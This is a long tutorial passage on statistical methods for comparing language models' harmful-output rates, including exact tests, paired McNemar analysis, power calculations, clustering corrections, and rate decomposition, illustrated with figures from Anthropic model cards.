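The p-value in Fisher's test is the total probability of the observed split and all splits that are at least as unlikely. When harmful outputs are rare, the conditional binomial test is simpler and gives almost the same answer. It treats each harmful output as a coin toss that assigns it to the earlier model with probability n₁/(n₁ + n₂), which is one half for samples of equal size. In 30 fair tosses, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 is about 0.10, and Fisher's test gives about the same value. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the halving could be due to chance.

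A one-sided test, which checks only for a fall, gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. But a two-sided test is the better default for harmful-output rates, because a new model can easily be less safe than the old one. One-sided tests suit some other questions. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes one for checking whether training has taught a model a rule, using only 24 test items. Switching to a one-sided test after seeing the counts in effect doubles the chance of a false alarm.

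When both models answer the same number of prompts and the new model gives no harmful answers, the earlier one must give at least 6 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in the conditional test. If the new model gives 1, the earlier one must give at least 8. If the new model gives 5, 10 or 20, the threshold for the earlier one is 15, 23 or 36, respectively. These thresholds are the same for 1,000 prompts per model as for a million, as long as harmful outputs are rare.

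A p-value doesn't show how large the improvement might be, so the evaluator also needs an interval. For the difference between two rates, the simple 95% interval is

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) ± 1.96√(p̂₁/n₁ + p̂₂/n₂)

which gives 0.10 ± 0.11 points in the example. For small counts, it is better to build the interval from the Wilson limits of the two rates. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits for each model. The difference then runs from

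(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − L₁)² + (U₂ − p̂₂)²)

to

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((U₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − L₂)²)

Here that means from a rise of 0.01 points to a fall of 0.22.

The ratio of the rates is often easier to interpret. The standard error of its natural logarithm is about √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂), which is 0.39 for counts of 20 and 10. The ratio of the new model's rate to the earlier model's is 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.07. An exact interval can be calculated from the new model's share of the harmful outputs, 10 of 30. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that share is 17% to 53%, and dividing each limit by one minus that limit gives ratios of 0.21 and 1.12.

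The exact version still works when one count is zero. If the count falls from 6 to 0, the interval for the ratio runs from 0 to 0.85. The evaluator can conclude that the rate fell, but possibly by as little as 15%.

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for these calculations. With 40 and 20 harmful outputs in 10,000 prompts each, the Wilson intervals are 0.29% to 0.54% and 0.13% to 0.31%. They overlap slightly, yet the conditional test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The margin of error for a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate margins because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions.

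### How many prompts a comparison needs

A test has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of a given size in 80% of repeated evaluations. The number of prompts needed depends on the standard error of the difference, which is about √((p₁ + p₂)/n) when each model receives n prompts and the harmful output rates, p₁ and p₂, are small.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all:

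p₁ − p₂ = 2.80 × √((p₁ + p₂)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of prompts per model:

n = 7.84(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

| Earlier rate | New rate | Prompts per model | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,350 | 47 and 24 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 24 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,300 | 353 and 282 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 5 per 100,000 | 470,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 8 per 100,000 | 3.5 million | 353 and 282 |

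Kaur's calculation for the second row gives 4,670 because it includes the 1 − p terms that the formula drops. Fisher's test is conservative, so it needs about 8% more prompts than the table shows to detect a halving.

The last column shows that the number of harmful outputs required depends only on the relative size of the fall. Detecting a halving takes about 71 in total, whatever the starting rate, while a fall of one fifth takes about 635 and a fall of one tenth about 2,800. When harmful outputs are rarer, the evaluator must go through more prompts to find each one. Using the same prompts for both models usually lowers these numbers, and oversampling prompts that are likely to draw a harmful answer can too.

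Many public test sets are far smaller than this. Kaur estimates the power of eight of them to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a power of 23%, and the largest set, with 2,100, has 59%. Finding no significant difference on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

Low power also exaggerates the improvements that do reach significance. With 520 prompts per model and a true fall in the harmful output rate from 1% to 0.5%, the evaluator can expect about 5 harmful outputs from the earlier model and 3 from the new one. If the new model produces 3, the difference is significant under the conditional test only if the earlier model produces at least 12, which would make the true halving look like a fall of at least three quarters.

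Unequal samples can help when new answers are expensive to collect. If the evaluator already has a very large number of results for the earlier model, the uncertainty in p₁ almost disappears and the new model needs only 7.84p₂/(p₁ − p₂)² prompts. For a fall from 2% to 1%, that is 784 prompts rather than 2,350. All these figures are for a single planned comparison, and testing many categories at once requires a stricter threshold.

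### When many prompts count as few

The calculations so far assume that results for different prompts are independent. But test sets often contain many variations on one template, and samples of real traffic often contain many messages from one user or conversation. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in such a cluster, it is more likely to do so for the others, so the sample contains less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

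The standard correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

D = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and r is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by D gives the effective sample size. Take 10,000 prompts written from 400 templates, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the set is worth about 2,900 independent prompts and its margin of error is 1.84 times as wide as the simple formula suggests. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% with prompts like these, an evaluator would need about 8,000 per model instead of 2,350.

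Clustering can be stronger than this in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured its effect on Anthropic models in three tests of ability. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.88, which implies a design effect of about 3.5. The multiplier was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 on another reading test. Harmful outputs are much rarer than wrong answers, so their design effects could be quite different.

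Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on tens of thousands of prompts in May 2025 and reported a harmful-output rate of 1.57% ± 0.30 points. Even 20,000 independent answers would give a 95% margin of only about 0.17 points. Anthropic may have widened its margin by treating translations of the same prompt as a cluster, but this is a guess.

When harmful outputs are rare, r is hard to estimate, and it may be easier to look at how the harmful outputs cluster. The earlier split of 40 to 20 had a p-value of about 0.01. If those outputs came in groups of four, each from a single template, the real comparison is 10 templates against 5, and the p-value rises to 0.30. In a sample of real conversations, one persistent user could produce most of one model's harmful outputs, so an evaluator should always check how many users they came from.

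The rule of three also assumes independent results. If 3,000 prompts come from 300 templates, and prompts from the same template always get the same kind of answer, the evaluator has only 300 independent results, and the upper limit is about 1% instead of 0.1%. Similarly, Kaur argues that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the model's last response, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

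Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster, and it can be unclear whether a count refers to prompts or responses. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 chat model. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts five times each and reported that on four prompts it gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful is unknown, because Anthropic counted prompts, not responses.

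Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires whole numbers of independent trials. One alternative is a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of harm vary from cluster to cluster. Another is a cluster bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending chat models against attacks spread over several messages, reports Wilson intervals for five sets of test dialogues and a bootstrap interval for their average. The bootstrap treats dialogues about the same harmful behaviour as one cluster.

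A bootstrap fails if the evaluator has found no harmful outputs, because every redrawn sample also has a rate of zero. It is also unreliable when only two or three clusters contain harmful outputs. In those cases, the evaluator can classify a cluster as harmful if any of its answers is harmful, then calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of harmful clusters. For 300 templates with no harmful answers, the two-sided upper limit is 1.2% of templates.

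## Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator knows which prompts each model failed on as well as how many. A test for independent samples ignores which prompts they were. How much this information narrows the margin of error depends on the kind of failures the models have.

### The table of outcomes

Suppose an earlier model and a new one each answer the same 10,000 prompts once. The earlier model gives 40 harmful answers and the new one gives 25. Both models give harmful answers to 20 of the prompts.

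| | New model harmful | New model harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model harmful | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Earlier model harmless | 5 | 9,955 | 9,960 |
| Total | 25 | 9,975 | 10,000 |

The models differ on 25 prompts, which statisticians call discordant. Only the earlier model failed on 20 of these, and only the new model failed on the other 5, so the new model has 15 fewer failures in total. The 20 failures that the models share count equally in both totals, so they don't affect the difference. The 9,955 prompts that both models handled safely add nothing to either total. Another million prompts that drew harmless answers from both models would lower both rates but wouldn't change the evidence about which model is safer.

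McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant prompts. It treats each one as a fair coin toss between the two models, as the conditional binomial test does with harmful outputs. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the earlier model fails and c the number on which only the new model fails. If c is the smaller, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

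For 20 against 5, the p-value is 2 × 68,406 / 33,554,432, or about 0.004. An evaluator who treated the two samples as independent would compare 40 with 25 instead, and would get a p-value of about 0.06 from the usual normal approximation or about 0.08 from the exact conditional test. That result would be inconclusive, even though the paired analysis of the same answers gives strong evidence of a fall.

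As with independent samples, a result can't be significant with fewer than 6 discordant prompts, however large the set. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rejected 15 of 20 flawed test items under one prompt and 18 of 20 under another. The outcomes differed on five items, four in one direction and one in the other, so the p-value was 0.38. Even a split of five to none would have given a p-value of 0.06.

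The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and found an average of 2%, compared with the nominal 5%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the worked example, the mid-p value is 0.0025, so the choice of version hardly matters. It matters more for a split of 16 to 6, where the exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. Evaluators should choose a version before they see the counts.

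### The paired standard error

The evaluator also needs to know how large the fall might be. Score each prompt 1 if only the earlier model fails, −1 if only the new model fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the fall in the rate, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. With one response per prompt, that works out to

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, the paired analysis gives a fall of 0.15 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.050 and a 95% margin of ±0.10. Treating the samples as independent raises the standard error to 0.081 and the margin to ±0.16, so the interval includes zero. The new rate is 0.625 times the old one, with an interval of about 0.46 to 0.85 for paired samples and 0.38 to 1.03 for independent samples.

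The advice to compare language models this way comes largely from Miller, who took it from older work in experimental statistics. He also gives the earlier formula for overlapping samples in the case where both models get exactly the same prompts, so the gain again depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' outcomes.

When harmful outputs are rare, ρ is roughly the number of shared failures divided by √(k₁k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the two models' totals. Here that is 20/√(40 × 25), or 0.63. (Miller's own illustration puts the reduction in variance at one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.)

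A reader can use this formula to estimate how much pairing would have narrowed the margin of error in a published comparison. The margin of ±0.52 points for the fall from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is calculated as if the two models' results were independent. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to ±0.38.

Miller recommends that developers publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. Without these or the results for each prompt, outsiders can't run a paired test. For this reason, Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had to treat the models' answers as independent when reanalysing published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant, though he notes that a paired analysis might have found fewer non-significant gaps. Totals of 40 failures for the earlier model and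 25 for the new one also don't determine the result of a paired test. The exact p-value would be 0.08 if the models shared no failures, and 0.00006 if the earlier model also failed on all 25 prompts that the new one failed.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. For 80% power, a paired comparison needs about 7.84 times the expected share of discordant prompts, divided by the square of the expected difference. With the example's rates, that is 8,700 prompts given to both models. If each model gets its own prompts, the comparison needs 22,600 per model.

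### When pairing gains little

If harmful answers come from rare random draws spread evenly over the prompts, the two models will seldom fail on the same one. Then ρ is close to zero, so pairing gains nothing, though it does no harm.

At the other extreme, each model fails every time on a small group of prompts and never on the rest. The correlation then depends only on how much the two groups overlap. A modestly updated model probably still fails on many of the same prompts as its predecessor, so pairing should help more when comparing those two than when comparing unrelated models.

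*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so they are only indirect evidence about how often both fail on the same prompt.

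Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models using millions of individual answers. On most tests, the variance of the paired difference between two models of similar accuracy was about the same as the variance of one model's score. It would be twice as large if the two models' results were independent, so the correlation between them was about 0.5. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds on other kinds of tests.

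Evidence is mixed on how much pairing helps when comparing rates of harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, 74% got at least one harmful answer, so rare failures were spread over most of the set. But they may contribute little to the average rate. If the additional 72% of requests each had a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer, they would add only 0.07 percentage points, far less than a few requests that fail reliably. As developers fix the reliable failures, the rare ones will probably make up more of what remains, and pairing will then help less.

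### Repeated responses to each prompt

Chance enters a comparison in two ways. Prompts differ in how they affect the two models, so another sample of prompts would give a different result. Responses to a single prompt also differ from one run to the next. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise. With K responses per prompt from each model, the variance of the estimated difference is

[ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K] / n

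where ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the models' chances of a harmful answer. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of a single response from each model. For a prompt with a chance p of a harmful answer, that variance is p(1 − p). Raising K shrinks the part that comes from responses and leaves ω² untouched.

The table below gives the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, for three invented cases. In all three, the expected failure rate is 0.40% for the earlier model and 0.25% for the new one. In the middle case, all the failures come from 80 prompts, each with a 50% chance of producing a failure in the earlier model and about a 31% chance in the new one.

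| Source of the failures | Correlation (one response) | 10,000 prompts, 1 response each | 10,000 prompts, 10 responses each | 100,000 prompts, 1 response each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same small chance on every prompt | 0 | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 80 unreliable prompts | 0.40 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Prompts that fail every time | 0.63 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.016 |

Ten responses per prompt help a lot in the first two cases but not at all in the last, where each repeat gives the same result. The final two columns use the same number of responses. New prompts from the same population do at least as well as repeats in every case, because they reduce both parts of the variance. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce or expensive to write.

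In Wang's data, the noise from responses was usually larger than the noise from questions once he paired the models, so averaging each model's responses to a question helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance with independent samples and one answer per question. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

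Averaging also raises the correlation between models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found a correlation of 0.59 between single errors from different models and 0.83 between their average errors on each question. A few extreme questions inflate the second figure, which is about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to them.

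An evaluator who has several responses per prompt from each model should first calculate the share of each model's responses to each prompt that are harmful, then analyse the differences between the two models' shares. Pooling all the responses would ignore the clustering within prompts. McNemar's test does not apply to these shares, but the paired standard error and a permutation test do. The permutation test, which Chandrahas includes in his software, repeatedly flips the sign of each prompt's difference at random to estimate how often chance alone would produce an average difference as large as the observed one.

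The repeats should cover every prompt, or a subset chosen without looking at the results. Suppose that, of the 80 unreliable prompts, the evaluator reruns only the 40 on which the earlier model failed and replaces the old results with the new ones. The earlier model would fail on about 20 of them the second time, and its failure rate would appear to halve even though the model had not changed.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, is a poor substitute for averaging repeated responses. Miller warns that it can bias the result or turn variance between responses into variance between prompts, which repeats can't reduce. A prompt with a 10% chance of a harmful answer will often produce none at temperature zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tested each prompt three times at that setting,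 and for every model a high share of prompts appeared free of failures. But repeats at temperature zero are often near copies, so the second and third may add little information.

### How far one response can be trusted

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a single response to a prompt matches the majority of repeated responses. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and a language model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts. When the majority was taken from only the five responses at one temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0.

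These figures describe mistakes about individual prompts, which largely cancel in an average over many prompts, so they don't mean that a rate based on single responses is wrong by 7.5%. One random response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the rate, but a majority vote does not. If every prompt had a 5% chance of a harmful answer, the true rate would be 5%, yet a majority vote over 20 responses would label almost no prompt harmful. Larsen's advice to collect at least three responses suits an evaluator who wants to know how a model usually treats a particular prompt. To estimate a rate, the evaluator should average the responses.

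His results also show that instability clusters by topic. For 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the majority label. None of the 15 self-harm requests varied this much. Repeating each prompt can therefore help one test much more than another with the same number of prompts.

### Which prompts the result describes

If each model always gave the same answer to a given prompt, we wouldn't need a significance test to conclude that the new model fails on 15 fewer of these 10,000 prompts. The p-value of 0.004 would matter only for a claim about a wider set of prompts, and the 10,000 would have to be a random sample from that set, as Miller's formulas assume. If staff wrote or hand-picked the prompts, a small p-value doesn't show that the improvement extends to real traffic.

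*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because it includes the chance involved in selecting the questions. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly over the population.

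Even rewording a prompt can change how often a model gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks* also tested 25 rewordings of each request, none designed as an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewording. An evaluator who wants results that reflect how users phrase such requests needs to sample the phrasings too, and treat rewordings of one request as a cluster.

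Dropping prompts after the test also changes what the result describes. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which audited language models for scam web addresses in their output, applied McNemar's test in two ways: once accounting for the models' content filters, and once using only the 637 of 1,377 prompts that every model completed. The smaller set allows a comparison of the models without their filters, but it provides little information about the other 740 prompts, where a filter may have been the main protection for users.

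## How a change in the mix of prompts moves the rate

A paired comparison requires both models to answer the same prompts. When the prompts differ, the rate of harmful answers can change only because one sample has a larger share of the kinds of prompts that draw them. Demographers have long had this problem with death rates. A country's death rate can rise while the risk of dying falls at every age, because the population has grown older.

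### Splitting a change into two parts

In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published what became the standard method for separating the two causes. Let w₁ₖ and w₂ₖ be the shares of prompts of kind k in the first and second evaluations, and let p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ be the two models' harmful-output rates on that kind. Then

R₂ − R₁ = Σ (p₂ₖ − p₁ₖ)(w₁ₖ + w₂ₖ)/2 + Σ (w₂ₖ − w₁ₖ)(p₁ₖ + p₂ₖ)/2

The first sum, the behaviour effect, adds up the changes in the model's rate on each kind of prompt, weighted by that kind's average share. The second sum, the mix effect, adds up the changes in each kind's share, weighted by the model's average rate on that kind. Vaupel and Canudas Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* makes the same division for averages that change continuously over time, such as the average age at childbearing.

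Suppose that 2% of the prompts in an evaluation are high-risk and draw a harmful answer 3% of the time, while the other 98% draw one 0.02% of the time. The total rate is 0.06% + 0.0196% = 0.0796%. If high-risk prompts make up only 1% of the next sample and the model stays the same, the total rate becomes 0.03% + 0.0198% = 0.0498%. The rate has fallen by 37%, entirely because the mix of prompts changed.

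Now let the developer also release a new model that is worse on both kinds.

| | Share before | Share after | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk prompts | 2% | 1% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Other prompts | 98% | 99% | 0.02% | 0.025% |
| Total rate | | | 0.0796% | 0.0598% |

The total rate falls by a quarter even though the new model is more likely to give a harmful answer to either kind of prompt. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Kitagawa's formula gives a behaviour effect of +0.0124 points and a mix effect of −0.0323 points, which add up to the observed fall of 0.0199 points.

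The size of each effect depends partly on the choice of weights, which is a convention. A bridge run would give 0.0498% for the earlier model and 0.0598% for the new one, so the behaviour effect weighted by the new mix alone is a rise of 0.0100 percentage points. Weighting by the old mix gives 0.0149 points, and Kitagawa's figure is the average of the two. When a model improves on some kinds of prompt and gets worse on others, the choice of weights can determine whether the behaviour effect is a rise or a fall.

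The formula also needs both models' rates on every kind of prompt, including kinds missing from the old test. Only a bridge run can supply the earlier model's rates on the missing kinds.

A kind of prompt that strongly affects the rate may not explain a change in it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives poverty as an example. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, while a shift in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, a topic on which a model often fails has no mix effect if its share of the prompts stays the same.

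The behaviour effect includes any change in the mix of prompts within a kind. Suppose that half of the high-risk prompts are crude, with a harmful-output rate of 1%, and half are subtle, with a rate of 5%. Together they give the 3% rate in the example. If three quarters of the high-risk prompts in the next batch are crude, the rate on high-risk prompts falls to 2%. An analyst who sorts prompts only into high-risk and other will record that as better behaviour. Sorting prompts into finer kinds reduces the problem, but when harms are rare, each kind soon has too few failures to estimate a rate.

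### Why rare harms are so exposed

In the example, 2% of the prompts produce 75% of the failures, so the total rate depends mostly on how many of these high-risk prompts the sample contains and how often the model fails on them. If their share falls by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, the total rate falls by about 7.5%. Few evaluators could rule out such a small change in the share between two samples of traffic.

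A change in the mix usually has less effect on the rate of a common failure. If the model made factual errors in 30% of its answers to the high-risk prompts and 10% of its other answers, the total error rate would be 10.4%. Halving the high-risk share would lower it to 10.2%, a relative fall of 2%. The size of the effect depends on how concentrated the failures are in certain kinds of prompts. A rare failure spread evenly over all prompts would have no mix effect, because the changes in the shares always add up to zero. But rare harms tend to be concentrated, since most people never ask for anything dangerous.

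Larger samples don't correct for a change in the mix of prompts. With ten million prompts in each evaluation, the unchanged model from the example would produce about 7,960 harmful outputs in the first and 4,980 in the second. The difference would be statistically significant, and a careless reader might conclude that the model had improved.

### When evaluators add or drop categories

The mix changes most abruptly when an evaluator revises the test. Anthropic has done this several times since Claude Opus 4.1, and it usually retests a few earlier models, so readers can see part of the revisions' effect.

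Opus 4.1 is the clearest example. Its rate was 1.24% when Anthropic tested it in English and 0.86% after Anthropic added five languages for the Claude Opus 4.5 card. The English rate stayed the same, so the whole drop comes from the added languages. Opus 4.1 failed less often in four of them than in English.

Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.22% over the six languages, a fall of 1.02 percentage points from Opus 4.1's launch figure. Anthropic published both models' rates in each language, so Kitagawa's formula can split the fall by cause. By that formula, about 0.7 points came from better behaviour and 0.3 from the added languages.

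The table below gives the harmful-output rates for every model that appears in at least two of the four cards from November 2025 to April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic reports margins of 0.03 to 0.12 points.

| Model | Opus 4.5 card | Opus 4.6 card | Sonnet 4.6 card | Mythos Preview card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
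| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.13% | 2.05% | 2.11% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69% | 1.30% | 1.38% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.31% | 0.32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.36% | 0.37% | 0.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 0.62% | 1.47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | – | 2.16% |

No retested model's rate went down from one card to the next. The first jump came in February 2026, when Anthropic added Hindi and a category on high-yield explosives, and attributed the changes in older models' results to new prompts and languages. Hindi accounted for almost none of the jump. Sonnet 4.5's average in the February card is 2.05% with or without Hindi, and its rate in English alone roughly doubled, from 0.69% to 1.40%.

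The remaining explanation is the new prompts, or possibly the grader. Anthropic lists 15 topics, including explosives. If each topic had an equal share of the prompts and nothing else changed, the increase would mean that Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to about 15% of the explosives prompts, and Opus 4.5 to about 2%. Those rates are plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the actual ones.

The revision changed the gaps between models as well as their rates. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 0.91 points above Opus 4.5's in November and 1.74 points above it in February, although each comparison ran both models on the same prompts. A bridge run puts both models on the same mix, but the gap it measures still applies only to that mix.

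The second jump, in the Mythos Preview card, has a clearer cause. Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, split disordered eating off from suicide and self-harm, and merged two sets of child-safety prompts into one. Mythos Preview gave unsuitable answers to more than 25% of the prompts on controlled substances, while Opus 4.6 did so for less than 5%. Anthropic attributes almost all of the 1.4-point gap between the two models to the new category.

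The arithmetic supports that explanation. If the new category makes up about one sixteenth of the prompts, it accounts for at least 1.56 points of Mythos Preview's 2.16% rate, or more than 70% of its failures. On the remaining prompts, Mythos Preview's rate would then be at most about 0.64%, and Opus 4.6's would be at least 0.45%.

Anthropic also ran a harder, English-only set of prompts that had no controlled-substances category. On this set, Mythos Preview's rate was 0.86% and Opus 4.6's was 0.81%, a difference well within the margin of error. The harder set also works as a control, because its categories stayed the same between cards. Opus 4.6's rate on it barely changed from the 0.82% reported in the Sonnet 4.6 card, while its rate on the standard set roughly doubled, from 0.37% to 0.73%. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 0.60% to 0.73% on the harder set but more than doubled on the standard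 set.

Mythos Preview therefore looks six times worse than Opus 4.6 by each model's launch figure, three times worse on the same standard test, and about equal when controlled substances are left out. None of these comparisons is simply wrong. Mythos Preview did handle drug questions worse, and the old test would have missed it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the next Opus model was also modestly weaker than Opus 4.6 on these questions and tended to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice. How much this weakness should count in an overall rate depends on how often people ask about drugs and how bad the answers are, and weighting every category equally takes neither into account.

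The prompts in a category can also change while its name stays the same. Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 1.45% of the new disordered-eating prompts, so moving such prompts out of the suicide and self-harm set should have lowered its rate on the remaining prompts. Instead, the rate rose from 0.25% (±0.12) to 0.59% (±0.22). Anthropic must have changed something else, perhaps the other prompts in the set or the way it graded them.

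New test cases can favour the new model too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added 12 harder cases to its test of malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding tool. Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of the malicious requests and Opus 4.6 refused 83.31%. Anthropic notes that earlier models scored lower than in previous system cards because they often failed to refuse the new tasks on creating ransomware. It doesn't explain how it chose the 12 cases. If staff wrote them because earlier models had failed on similar requests, part of the new model's lead would come from that choice.

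### Prompts kept because an earlier model failed

Prompts that have just drawn harmful answers are informative to test again, since most others draw harmless answers from every model, but choosing prompts by their results introduces regression to the mean. Francis Galton described this effect in the 1880s after finding that the children of very tall parents were usually tall, but less so than their parents. An extreme result is usually due partly to a lasting cause and partly to luck, and only the lasting cause carries over to the next measurement.

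A test set of 10,000 prompts might contain three kinds. A model has a 50% chance of giving a harmful answer on each of 100 prompts, a 5% chance on each of 1,000, and a 0.1% chance on each of the other 8,900. One run would produce about 109 harmful answers: 50 from the first kind, 50 from the second and 9 from the third. If the evaluator ran the same model again on those 109 prompts, it would give a harmful answer to only about 27, nearly all of them from the first kind. Most of the failures that didn't recur happened by chance on prompts that the model usually handles well.

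Suppose the evaluator cuts the set to 1,000 prompts to make the test cheaper, keeping all 109 failures and a random 891 of the rest. The earlier model's rate on this set, based on its stored answers, is 10.9%. A new model that behaves exactly like the earlier one will have a rate of about 3.5%. It will appear to have cut harmful outputs by two thirds, and the difference would be highly significant in a paired test on the same prompts.

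Collecting fresh answers from the earlier model fixes this example, because its second score will also be about 3.5%. It doesn't remove the selection bias already described for bridge runs, which works against the model whose failures supplied the prompts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' chances of a harmful answer to a given prompt. On the prompts that the earlier model failed once, the expected rates in a new run are

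earlier model: average of p₁² / average of p₁

new model: average of p₁p₂ / average of p₁

where the averages run over the original pool. If the models are equally safe overall and their chances vary equally from prompt to prompt, the average of p₁p₂ can't be larger than the average of p₁². The new model will therefore look at least as safe as the earlier one, and it will look safer unless the two have the same chance on every prompt. The bias is small for a light update and large for a model with quite different weak spots.

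Choosing the prompts with a third model avoids a built-in bias towards either of the models being compared. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, built one of their test sets roughly this way. They generated 3,600 candidate conversations, collected ten responses to each from Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept the 360 most likely to draw the unwanted behaviour. They then ran the experiment on new responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noted that the prompts don't represent realistic use. Haiku's rate on the 360 would have been too high if it had been taken from the responses used to rank them. A third model can still share more weaknesses with one of the compared models than with the other, especially if it comes from the same developer.

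Whole categories regress to the mean too. Suppose there are 20 categories with 500 prompts each, and the true harmful-output rate is 1% in all of them. Each should yield about 5 failures, but by chance the worst will typically yield 9 or 10. If the developer works on that category and then tests it with fresh prompts, the count will probably fall to around 5 even if the work achieved nothing. Luck is a likely explanation if the worst category's count falls while the average of the other 19 rises slightly.

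### When users change what they ask

The mix of prompts in real traffic shifts even though nobody chooses it. The best published example comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with "disempowerment potential" on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. These are conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user hands moral judgments or important personal decisions to the model. This category is broader than answering a forbidden request, but the measurement problem is the same because a grader, here Claude Opus 4.5, labels something rare.

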